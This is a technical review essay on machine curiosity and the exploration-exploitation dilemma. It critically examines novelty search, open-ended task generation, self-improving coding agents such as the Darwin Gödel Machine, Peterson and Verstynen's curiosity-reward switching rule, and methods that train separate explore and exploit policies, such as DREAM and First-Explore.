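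People often have an even more specific clue, because they know which question they want answered. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who can't put a novel down until she finds out what happened. Her curiosity is directed at one missing piece of information and ends when she gets it. She then goes back to the bookshop for a different novel. Ady and colleagues argue that research on machine curiosity hasn't explored these properties well. The formulas above score each thing the agent might look at, but none of them represents a question.

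### Novelty search in deceptive mazes

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave the best-known early demonstration that a search can succeed without aiming at its target. They introduced their method, novelty search, in 2008 and tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). The task was to find a small neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm started with a population of simple networks, scored them, and made new ones by randomly changing those that scored highest.

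Robots are ordinarily scored by fitness, which here is a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of a run. But the mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot in one of these scores well, and any change that sends it back towards the real route lowers its score. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive, and compare it to a finger trap, which tightens when you pull and has to be pushed to get free.

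Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here x is the place where the robot ended up, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots ended up. Those other robots come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were very novel when they first appeared. A robot that finishes in a crowded corner scores low, even if the corner is beside the goal. The algorithm checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

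| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 trials, compared with 56,000 for fitness-based search, which aims for the goal. In the hard maze, fitness-based search worked no better than selecting robots at random.

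Later experiments with harder mazes gave a similar result. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compares novelty search with surprise search, which favours behaviour that departs from a prediction based on earlier generations. In a very hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and surprise search in 99. In an extremely hard maze, they succeeded in 48 and 67. Searching by distance to the goal never succeeded in either maze.

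The last row of the table shows how novelty search depends on the maze being closed. With two walls missing, a robot could wander into the empty space outside, where every direction led somewhere new, so the search collected ways of leaving the maze. Inside the closed maze, the robots ran out of easy ways to be different and had to learn to steer round walls.

These results are strong evidence against optimising a misleading score, but weaker evidence against seeking reward. The designers wanted a robot that reached the goal, and distance to the goal was only a proxy for that. A reward-maximising planner with beliefs about the maze would also try unfamiliar corridors, because one of them may lead to the goal. Novelty search gets some of the benefit of such planning without representing those beliefs.

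### Tasks that the system makes for itself

An agent can end up in only so many places in a maze, so later systems tried to avoid running out by also producing new problems. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley published in 2019, keeps a growing collection of environments, each paired with an agent. It makes new environments by changing old ones, for instance by making the ground rougher, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also tests agents in one another's environments so that a skill learned for one problem can help with another in a way nobody planned. For example, if an agent trained on rough ground walks better on smooth ground than the agent trained there, it replaces that agent.

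The difficulty limits ensure that the agents can learn from each new task, but not that the task is worth learning. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition of open-endedness, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises as a system's capacity to produce sequences of artifacts that are novel and learnable from an observer's perspective. Roughly, the observer can't foresee the next artifact from the earlier ones, but gets better at predicting the sequence by studying it. Random static doesn't meet the definition because studying it doesn't help, and neither does a repeating pattern, because it soon stops being novel. Whether a sequence qualifies also depends on the observer, since a series of mathematical proofs may be open-ended to a mathematician but unlearnable to a child.

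Even this definition could admit an endless supply of dull tasks. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to identify them. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that such models are trained on a great deal of writing about what interests or bores people. OMNI first weights each task by learning progress, measured as the recent change in the agent's success rate. A falling rate also counts, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. OMNI then gives the language model the tasks the agent already does well and has it predict which others people would find interesting to learn next. The weight of every task labeled boring is multiplied by 0.001.

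The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If an agent makes equal learning progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would make it spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks. The penalty cuts this to 0.6% if the language model judges every task correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI did better than both learning progress alone and random task selection in Crafter and two other environments.

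The extension *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a language model write new tasks as computer code. A second check compares each finished task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly different.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to AI programs. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be produced in practice, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests the result.

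The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent's chance of being picked as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it has, but never reaches zero. This selection rule resembles the upper-confidence rules for bandits.

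After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on 50 problems from a second benchmark, Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
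| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The researchers label the third row "without open-ended exploration", but that system also exploits poorly, because it has to build on its latest version and can't go back after a bad change. The second row is a better test of exploration, because that system always builds on the best agent it has. The full system beats it by about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, though the Polyglot difference is only four problems out of 50. On SWE-bench, the final agent's line of descent included two versions that scored below their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would probably have dropped that line.

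Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the system so that it can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make changes. They ran each version five times on two tasks outside ordinary programming: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The full system's median scores were 0.71 and 0.37. Without the archive they were 0 and 0.12, though the runs varied widely. The gap on the first task is inflated because the original agent scored zero for failing to answer in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning that format. Removing the archive also removed the ability to return to an earlier version. The researchers say their results, from fixed tasks and tests, don't establish that such improvement can continue without limit.

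Choosing a parent raises the problem that Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe, because an agent's own score measures what it can do now, while the choice should depend on what its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a score for a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This score is closer to a forecast, but the system still has to produce some descendants before it has any evidence to base the score on.

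### Whether the designer supplies a hidden goal

Arguably, none of these searches is free of a target, because somebody had to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because the task was to reach a place. If they had described robots by how many times they turned round, the search might have filled its archive with robots spinning at the starting point.

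In their own experiments, the designer had to choose a sensible kind of description, but it didn't have to be precise. When they described each robot only by its fitness, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That description treats robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, even in opposite parts of the maze, so it hides many of the steps along the real route. Other changes made little difference. Recording 200 points along a robot's path instead of its final position didn't significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into squares and recording only the robot's final square slowed it significantly only with the two coarsest grids, and even those led to solutions. Of 960 runs with grids of various sizes, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials.

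A description of this sort also doesn't include the goal's location. If the designers moved the goal to another corner, every fitness score would change, but the formula for novelty would stay the same. The critic is right that the description favours some discoveries over others, as do the walls that keep the robots inside, but this influence is much weaker than that of a target.

OMNI's judge has more definite preferences. Its instructions ask the language model for as many interestingly different skills as possible, by human standards. In Crafter, the researchers also decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, so the experiment partly tests whether the model agrees with them. Zhang and colleagues defend using a judge by arguing that agents exploit simple formulas, for example by producing endless trivial variations to satisfy a measure of novelty. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that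 a task that would teach a person a lot may teach a machine very little, because the machine knows different things and learns differently. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. An agent that relies on human taste may also overlook subjects that no human has yet found interesting.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's explicit goal is a higher benchmark score. That score affects every choice of parent, and the purpose of the archive is to raise it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could change its tasks as it runs, which they regard as closer to a truly open-ended process.

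The objection also applies to formulas such as information gain, because somebody has to choose the hypotheses about which the agent gains information. An agent that can't look at everything needs some preference about where to look, but that preference isn't necessarily a hidden task. The persistence test from the first section can help to distinguish the two. Lehman and Stanley used the search as a means to get a robot that solved the maze. But if they had removed the check that stops the search, it would have continued after the first robot reached the goal. The next robot to finish there would have scored lower for novelty, because another had already done so.

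## A rule that switches between a curiosity policy and a reward policy

Pure novelty search ignores reward while it runs. An animal that has to eat, or a program that has to earn reward, can't do that, so it needs a way to divide its time between learning and collecting reward. Erik Peterson and Timothy Verstynen, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue for a separate exploration policy. They claim that if exploration aims only at learning, the explore-exploit dilemma disappears and a simple rule is enough to decide when to explore.

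The claim has changed over time. In a short conference paper, *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2019) conjectured that all exploration is a search for information and added, "Reward value doesn't matter." In August 2019, in a longer preprint with the same title, they said their solution had the properties expected of an optimal answer to the original dilemma, including no regret. By October they described exploration as an open-ended search for any new information. In the November abstract, they conceded that exploring an uncertain world with a specific goal always brings some regret, and claimed a "no regret solution" only for a competition between seeking reward and seeking information. The 2020 version had a new title, and the page for its code, CoAxLab's *infomercial*, describes the method as replacing a problem that can't be solved with a related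 one that can.

*Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022) gives the fullest account. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't seem to have been published in a journal.

On this account, the classic dilemma arises only if exploring and exploiting share the objective of collecting reward, and the agent is uncertain what an action will bring before it acts. For example, a bee that leaves a good flower to look for a better one may come home with less pollen. Peterson and Verstynen keep the uncertainty but drop the shared objective. Their bee leaves the flower to learn about the meadow, so it can succeed even if it returns without pollen.

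### Four axioms and a boredom threshold

To make learning an objective, the agent needs a number for how much an observation is worth. Peterson and Verstynen base it on memory, which they treat as a list of numbers, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons or the estimated payout of each arm. An observation changes the list, and its information value, I, depends on the change. They propose four axioms:

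1. I varies continuously with the change in memory, so an observation that changes nothing is worth nothing.
2. I is at its lowest when every number in memory changes by the same amount.
3. I is never negative, even if the agent later suffers from what it learned.
4. If the agent keeps making the same observation, I falls below a fixed threshold in a finite time.

In this account, the agent's beliefs don't have to be accurate or useful. Peterson and Verstynen accept that learning a falsehood also has positive value, and they point out that people seek out fiction and conspiracy theories.

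If we take the second axiom literally, it can give zero value to an informative lesson. Suppose an agent's memory holds its probabilities for heads and tails, and these change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. Both probabilities have changed by 0.4, so the axiom gives the lesson a value of zero, the lowest possible, even though the information gain is 0.53 bits. The August 2019 version avoids the problem by comparing only changes of the same total size. Peterson and Verstynen measure I by information gain in the simulations, so the literal reading doesn't affect their results.

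The threshold in the fourth axiom, written η, represents boredom. The agent stops exploring an observation once its information value is η or less. Without this threshold, small random fluctuations in memory could keep the agent watching noise forever. Peterson and Verstynen suggest that animals tune their boredom to their surroundings, but they have no way to derive the best η for a given environment and say they will work on this next.

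The curiosity policy always takes the action with the highest information value and never acts at random. In a bandit that gave out coloured symbols instead of rewards, it collected more information in fewer steps than a slightly noisy version of the same policy. It visits everything it can reach at least once and returns only to places where it can learn more.

### The joint objective and the switching rule

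Peterson and Verstynen then define a joint objective for an agent that wants both reward and information. In each round, the agent scores whichever of the two is larger, and it tries to maximise the expected value of

max(I₁, R₁) + max(I₂, R₂) + … + max(I_T, R_T),

where R is the reward. A round that brings 0.6 units of reward and 0.28 bits of information therefore counts as 0.6. From this they derive a rule: compare the total reward expected from the reward policy with the total information expected from the curiosity policy, and follow whichever policy promises more.

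Animals rarely know these totals, so the version in the simulations looks only at the previous round:

follow the reward policy if R_(t−1) ≥ I_(t−1) − η; otherwise follow the curiosity policy.

Peterson and Verstynen call this a kind of win-stay lose-switch rule. It keeps or changes the policy being followed, whereas Robbins's rule of that type keeps or changes the coin. They cite Robbins for the claim that the strategy's regret is bounded in an unchanging environment, but he bounded the average loss per toss, so the total can still grow for as long as the game lasts.

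When rewards are 0 or 1, the reward policy normally stays in control after a success, and the curiosity policy takes over after a failure unless the agent learned almost nothing from the last pull. The agent therefore explores most where rewards are rare. If an arm gives a reward every time, exploration can stop at once. The 2019 proof excludes this case by requiring that rewards are never certain, and Peterson and Verstynen suggest that a more natural remedy would be satiety, where an agent that has had enough reward seeks less of it. When rewards are only 0 or 1, an agent loses no reward by staying with an arm that always gives 1. But the 2022 version allows rewards of any size, so the agent may never discover that the next arm gives 5.

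### How the rule performed

Peterson and Verstynen compared eight agents on bandit tasks. One followed the switching rule, one chose at random, and one picked arms with probabilities that rose with their estimated reward. The other five added a bonus to the reward. One gave the bonus for information gain, one for novelty and one for varied choices, and two based it on a count of past pulls.

| Task | Arms | What makes it hard |
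|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 | One arm pays 80% of the time, the others 20% |
| Sparse | 10 | The best arm pays 2% of the time, the others 1% |
| Deceptive | 10 | The best arm's payout falls, then recovers, over the first 20 trials |
| Large | 121 | Payouts vary widely, with one best arm |
| Changed | 121 | After training on the large task, the best arm becomes the worst |

The switching agent matched or beat the others overall. Peterson and Verstynen say its advantages, where it had any, were small except on the deceptive task. On that task, the other strategies did little better than chance because early results led them away from the arm that would later be best. The small differences elsewhere are still of some interest because the curiosity policy never uses reward to choose what to explore.

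As in the mazes with dead ends, the failures came from relying on a misleading score. A reward-seeking planner that knew payouts could change would have reason to recheck a disappointing arm. None of the eight agents planned this way or used Thompson sampling. The agent with an upper-confidence bonus differed from UCB1 because it added the bonus to the reward from which it learned each arm's value.

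These comparisons used roughly the ten best parameter settings out of 1,000 for each agent on each task. Peterson and Verstynen also added up the reward over all 1,000 settings to measure how much each agent depended on good tuning, and the switching agent was clearly ahead on every task. This matters in practice because nobody tunes an animal's parameters for each new environment. But the result depends on which settings count as plausible. The switching agent's boredom threshold ranged from a billionth to 0.01, so it was never set high enough to cut off exploration early. Several other agents had a randomness parameter that ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. At one end of that range an agent chooses almost at random, and at the other it almost always takes the arm that looks best. The novelty bonus ranged from 1 to 100 in tasks where no reward exceeded 1. These wide ranges may explain some of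 the other agents' sensitivity to tuning.

The last test was a foraging task on a grid with 20 food targets, each giving off a noisy scent. An agent could move in four directions and earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent on a target. Peterson and Verstynen compared the switching agent with one that added information gain to its reward, one that followed the scent, and one that moved at random. Over 100 training runs, the switching and information-gain agents both learned to reach the maximum of 200, and the switching agent got there sooner. The other two didn't improve. This shows that the rule can work outside bandits, though the test included only one other agent that learns.

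### What the proof leaves standing

The last round of the earlier two-arm game, with B still untried, shows a gap in the derivation. A's 0.6 chance of paying is already known, so the agent learns nothing from it, and A scores 0.6 on average under the joint objective. B pays half the time and scores 1. When it fails, the agent still learns 0.28 bits and scores 0.28, so B's average is 0.64. B is therefore the better choice under the joint objective, but the rule picks A because A's expected reward of 0.6 is larger than B's expected information of 0.28. When rewards are random, the larger of two averages can be smaller than the average of the larger amount, so the rule can miss the best choice under the joint objective.

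A better derivation might fix this, but it would still prove the rule optimal for the joint objective, whereas the classic dilemma is about reward. An agent that tries all four arms of the simple task once gives up 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units of expected reward on the three worse arms. Under the joint objective, some of those pulls can count as successes because the agent learned from them. They still add to its regret, which is measured in reward, and the Lai-Robbins bound on regret applies to this agent as to any other.

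Boredom worsens long-run performance in a bandit whose payouts never change, because the agent's information value eventually stays below η and only the reward policy acts from then on. If the best arm happened to fail on every pull before that point, the agent may never return to it. The chance of this is small but fixed, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A lower threshold makes the mistake less likely but lengthens the search.

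The joint objective also gives a bit learned in the last round as much weight as one learned in the first, although only the earlier one can improve later choices.

### Comparing bits with dollars

The rule needs to compare a reward with an amount of information, and the result depends on the units. Suppose arm A pays 60 cents every time. Arm B pays nothing, but each pull shows the agent one toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The agent expects 0.28 bits from the first toss and less from each later one. To keep the example simple, set η to zero and let the agent compare what it expects from the next pull of each arm. If heads and tails come up about equally often, it behaves as follows:

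| Unit of reward | A's payout | Tosses before the agent settles on A |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 60 | 0 |
| Dollars | 0.60 | 0 |
| Tens of dollars | 0.06 | 10 |
| Hundreds of dollars | 0.006 | 118 |

The dollar amounts are the same in every row, but an agent that counts in hundreds of dollars gives up about $71 to study the coin, while one that counts in dollars never studies it. Changing the unit of information can also change the agent's choice. In the last-round example above, B scored 0.64 and A scored 0.60 under the joint objective. With natural logarithms, B's information is worth 0.19 instead of 0.28, so B's score falls to 0.597 and A becomes the better choice.

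The full rule, which compares totals, can also make the agent explore oddly late. With 1,000 rounds left, the agent in the last row expects 1,000 × 0.006 = 6 from A and about 4.4 bits from the coin, so it starts with A. The coin's expected total becomes larger only when about 680 rounds remain. If the coin's bias were useful to know, the agent would have put off learning it for about 320 rounds.

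A pure reward-maximiser doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the value of every plan by 100 and leaves the plans in the same order. Information-directed sampling, which compares squared regret with bits, also makes the same choices in any unit of reward. UCB1 does depend on scale, since its bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but its designer can use the goal of low regret to work out how to rescale the bonus when the range changes. The switching rule has no separate goal that its designer could use to scale reward against curiosity.

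The boredom threshold, η, doesn't supply one either. It is subtracted from the information, so no threshold could make the agent that counts in cents toss the coin. In the August 2019 simulations, where all rewards were 0 or 1, Peterson and Verstynen tuned η separately for each of four bandits. The largest value they chose, 0.053, was about nine million times the smallest, 0.0000000058.

Peterson and Verstynen justify putting the two quantities on equal terms by conjecturing that collecting reward and collecting information are equally important for survival. They don't prove it, and even if it is true, it doesn't determine how many bits of information are equivalent to a gram of pollen. Food and water are both necessary, but a thirsty animal with plenty of food should look for water. Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in a review of curiosity research that curiosity has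 to be balanced with other drives, such as safety and hunger. Peterson and Verstynen themselves say that reward and information aren't interchangeable, since a student who shares an idea still has all of it, unlike a rat that shares a potato chip. If so, it is hard to see why a rule should subtract one from the other or rank them against each other.

### The case for the swap

Peterson and Verstynen ask whether their argument is a sleight of hand that changes the problem, and answer "Yes". They argue that the new problem may be the one animals actually face. Curiosity helps an animal build a model of its world, notice when the world has changed, recover from injury and find its way past misleading rewards. An animal can't foresee most of these benefits when it explores. Their second conjecture is that curiosity is enough for every exploration problem in which learning is possible, and they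 regard this as a question for experiments.

This reply is persuasive because the value of information is so hard to calculate. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* similarly argues that when an agent can't compute what information is worth, valuing it for itself may encourage exploration that turns out to be useful. A rule that overvalues trivia could still collect more reward than a failed attempt at exact planning.

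In some environments, an agent may be able to seek information while giving up little reward. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) compares agents that maximise information with agents that maximise reward in a changing world. Each agent can either observe or commit to a choice that may bring reward. Committing produces feedback that on average carries more information than an observation, so the information-seekers also have reason to commit. As the world becomes more stable and its feedback more reliable, both kinds of agent shift towards pure exploitation, though the information-seekers shift less sharply.

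But why an agent has curiosity is a separate question from whether curiosity is one of its objectives. Evolution or an engineer might give an agent curiosity because curious agents tend to gain more reward over a lifetime. Curiosity is then instrumental for the designer, but it is still an objective of its own inside the agent, and it can persist where it serves no purpose. The coin in the table never gives a reward and has no bearing on A, yet with the right units the agent tosses it 118 times before moving on. That meets both conditions of the persistence test, so Peterson and Verstynen's agent does have a separate objective with terminal value, even if one rejects the claim that this removes the dilemma.

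They also make predictions that could distinguish such an agent from a reward-seeker with an exploration bonus. The presence of reward should affect when the agent explores, but not how. Each of its exploratory choices should be predictable, because the curiosity policy is deterministic. Its behaviour should also fall into distinct periods of exploring and exploiting. A planner would not fit the first prediction, because it explores where it expects reward.

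### Curiosity that doesn't have to pay

Although Peterson and Verstynen write about learning for its own sake, they mostly judge the rule by the reward it collects. Ady and colleagues instead judge a machine by whether it would behave in a recognisably curious way. By that standard, curiosity doesn't have to increase the agent's return.

Ady and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world with places that made it curious about a particular target. The agent went straight to the target, and over time it came to prefer the places that made it curious. They then removed the agent's properties one at a time to see which parts of this behaviour depended on each. *Specific Machine Curiosity* (Ady, 2023) extends the approach with "Curiosity Bandits", in which a researcher can change the curiosity mechanism without changing the learning algorithm or the environment. Ady observes that researchers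 rarely compare curiosity algorithms with one another. Peterson and Verstynen's bandit tests, for instance, compared one measure of information with several ways of seeking reward.

The two accounts also differ over what makes curiosity stop. In Peterson and Verstynen's agent, it stops when an observation no longer changes the agent's memory by much, and it may stop earlier if the last reward was large. For Ady and colleagues, curiosity stops when the agent has its answer, even if there is plenty more to learn. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who separated exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom or find stimulation. Peterson and Verstynen propose a search for any new information, which has no particular question behind it and looks closer to the second kind.

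## Training one policy to explore and another to exploit

Peterson and Verstynen's rule chooses between two policies that already exist. Someone who builds a learning agent also has to decide how to train them. The common approach is to train a single policy on a mixed reward,

r = r_e + λ·r_i.

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, r_i is an intrinsic reward for something like novelty, and λ is the weight on r_i. The designer hopes the agent will explore at first and turn to the task as the novelty wears off. This often fails, and several groups have instead trained separate policies for exploring and exploiting.

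### Problems with a mixed reward

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) describes three problems with the mixed reward. The reward keeps changing as novelty fades, and the results depend heavily on both λ and how fast the intrinsic reward decays.

How long an agent explores depends on the size of its novelty bonus and how fast the bonus decays. For example, an agent can choose between two rooms. It knows the first room well and earns 0.2 there on each visit. The second room is empty, and the agent expects no task reward there, but it gets a novelty bonus of λ/√N on its Nth visit. If λ is 1, the bonus stays above 0.2 for 24 visits, so the agent goes in 24 times. If λ is 10, it goes in 2,499 times. If λ is 0.1, it never goes in, and it would miss the reward if the room did contain one. Faster decay also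 reduces the number of visits. With λ at 1, if the agent's count rises by five on each visit instead of one, it goes in only four times.

The fading bonus also makes the agent's estimates go out of date. When λ is 1, the fourth visit brings a bonus of 0.5 and the hundredth brings 0.1. An agent that learned the room's value from its early visits will later overrate the room and every corridor leading to it. Most learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but this bonus also depends on the number of past visits.

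Schäfer and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 100 on two simple tasks. At many settings, agents trained on the mixed reward did much worse or learned nothing. Designers usually try many settings and report the best one. Schäfer and colleagues object that this search is itself a form of exploration. If one setting happens to steer the agent towards the goal, the agent gets credit for some exploring that the designer did.

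### Learning from another policy's experience

Off-policy learning, which trains one policy on experience gathered by another, can avoid these problems. Suppose an explorer opens the left door of a room, finds a dead end and earns no extrinsic reward. An exploiter can learn from that record that the door leads nowhere, whatever the explorer's reason for opening it. The exploiter learns only from the extrinsic reward, so its target doesn't change as the novelty fades.

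Earlier systems separated exploration from exploitation in other ways. Go-Explore (2019), from a group that included Lehman, Stanley and Clune, kept an archive of the places it had reached in a game, returned to one of them and explored from there. It then trained a policy to repeat its best routes reliably. Never Give Up (2020), from DeepMind, trained one network to follow a family of policies that gave different weights to novelty, including a weight of zero.

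In Decoupled RL, a method by Schäfer and colleagues, the explorer learns from the mixed reward and takes all the actions during training. The exploiter learns from the explorer's records, using only the extrinsic reward. The final test measures only the exploiter's performance.

They tested it on two kinds of task. DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, but each move right carries a small penalty, and a single move left makes the corner unreachable. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts on a grid with ten rows, and once in a billion with thirty. Hallway is a corridor in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and then more for staying there. In some versions the corridor continues past the goal, so an agent that keeps looking for new places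 has to give up the reward for staying.

On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled methods came close to the best possible return at almost every value of λ. In Hallway, no method learned much when λ was very large or very small, though two of the decoupled methods were slightly less sensitive to λ.

The evidence for higher returns is weaker. Schäfer and colleagues report that on some of the harder tasks their exploiters reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single policy. But if we compare the best version of each kind on each of the eleven tasks, a decoupled agent had the highest average return during training on only two, and tied on another. That comparison somewhat favours the single policies, because there were twice as many versions of them. The more convincing benefit is that a designer doesn't have to choose λ so carefully.

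### When the explorer's data don't fit

The exploiter has to learn from records of where the explorer went. If the two policies behave very differently, many of these records show actions the exploiter would never take, and few show the actions it takes most often.

One standard correction is to weight each record by

ρ = π_exploit(a | s) / π_explore(a | s),

the exploiter's probability of taking action a in state s divided by the explorer's. Suppose the exploiter would take an action 90% of the time and the explorer takes it 1% of the time. The weight is then 90, so a single record counts as much as ninety ordinary ones, and one unlucky result can throw the exploiter off course. In the opposite case the weight is about 0.01, and the exploiter learns almost nothing from the record.

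Schäfer and colleagues found that such unstable weights seemed to coincide with some of the sudden drops in the exploiter's performance, and capping the weights didn't help much. A version based on Q-learning, which doesn't need them, did well in DeepSea but failed in Hallway. It averaged −0.13 in the shortest corridor with a count-based bonus, compared with 0.85 for a single policy trained on the mixed reward.

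They also trained an explorer on intrinsic reward alone. On the small DeepSea grid, the exploiter solved the task even though the explorer never earned high returns. In a longer Hallway, the two policies drifted further apart and the exploiter's training seemed to suffer. An unconstrained explorer may not give the exploiter the experience it needs. Penalizing differences between the policies reduced the drift and made the results steadier, but it also limits how independently the explorer can behave.

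Neural networks introduce instabilities that make it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the split. Rezan's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods*, avoided this problem by using tables that store a separate number for every combination of state and action. It compared an agent that used one table for the mixed reward with agents that used two, one for exploring and one for exploiting. The intrinsic reward for an action in a given state grew with the time since the agent had last tried it there.

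The agents with two tables usually did better, but the exceptions are informative:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed maze | Two tables slightly better than one |
| Maze where a shorter route opens | Two tables find it smoothly; one table finds it after a temporary drop |
| Maze where the known route closes | One table adapts faster |
| DeepSea, up to 30 rows | Best with two tables and an explorer that also seeks task reward |
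| Hallway | Best with two tables and an explorer that ignores task reward |

When the known route closed, the exploiting table still held high values for it, and the agent needed time to unlearn them. The single table was noisier because of the bonus, but it adjusted sooner.

How separate the explorer's and exploiter's objectives should be depends on the problem, even among problems as small as DeepSea and Hallway. In DeepSea, an explorer that ignored task reward might reach the goal only once, which left the exploiter little to learn from, and this version failed on the largest grid. In Hallway, an explorer that sought task reward got caught in a loop, repeatedly leaving the goal and returning to collect the reward for arriving, when it could have earned more by staying.

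### DREAM and the information a task needs

An explorer that seeks novelty may collect a lot of information that the exploiter can't use. One alternative is to reward the explorer for finding the information the exploiter needs. Researchers developed this idea mainly in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. For example, a robot might practise cooking in many kitchens and then have to find its way round one it has never seen.

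*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in training one policy for both jobs. A robot cook, for example, has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it can find them. Early in training it does both badly. If it happens to find the ingredients but ruins the meal, it learns from the poor result that searching was a waste of time.

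Their system, DREAM, gets round this by giving every training kitchen an identification number. Training has three parts, which run side by side:

1. The exploiter learns to cook with the help of a short code, z, that a network computes from the kitchen's number. It doesn't have to explore, because the code can tell it where things are. A penalty on the amount of information in z pushes the network to leave out anything the exploiter doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls.
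2. The explorer, which doesn't see the number, learns to gather observations that reveal z.
3. A decoder learns to work out z from those observations. In a new kitchen, where the number means nothing, the exploiter uses the decoder's version of z.

The explorer's reward for each step is

log q(z | everything seen so far) − log q(z | everything seen before this step) − c,

where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct code and c is a small charge for each step. This is information gain, but only about things that matter for the task. The shop that paid to learn a customer's full ranking shows the difference. Since showing every product is always the best action there, the exploiter needs no information about the customer. The ideal code is empty, and the explorer has nothing to look for.

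Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM is consistent, meaning that if the explorer, exploiter and code are each optimal for their own objectives, together they get as much reward as an exploiter that is given the problem's identity from the start. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the best policies, that the exploration episode is long enough, and that the agent can discover everything relevant in one episode, which rules out irrevocable mistakes. If the last assumption fails, more exploration episodes can compensate.

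The result shows that two objectives can lead to the same behaviour as one if the designer fits the explorer's objective to the task. But Liu and colleagues count only the reward the agent earns after exploring. Like the cosmetics company that tests several creams before selling one, DREAM loses nothing by doing badly during the trial. A designer who also cares about reward during the trial still has to decide how much to explore.

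One test of DREAM was a grid where the agent had to reach one of four places, each served by a bus of a different colour. The buses' destinations changed from problem to problem, and in one version a map showed them all. DREAM learned to visit the map first and then take the right bus. Two methods that trained a single policy got no more reward than an agent that never explored, because they walked to the goal instead of taking a bus. Even ideal Thompson sampling did worse, because it guesses where the buses go and acts as if the guess were correct, which gives it no reason to visit the map.

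### First-Explore

DREAM must be trained repeatedly on the same numbered problems, which is difficult if every training problem is new. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) removes this requirement by rewarding the explorer directly for how well the exploiter does next.

During training, the explorer plays an episode, which is a full run of the task. The exploiter then plays its own episode, with access to everything the explorer has seen so far. If the exploiter gets more reward than in any of its earlier episodes on that problem, the system counts the explorer's episode as informative and trains the explorer to act that way more often. The exploiter learns to imitate its own episodes that equal or beat its previous best. The reward the explorer gets in its own episodes does not affect its training.

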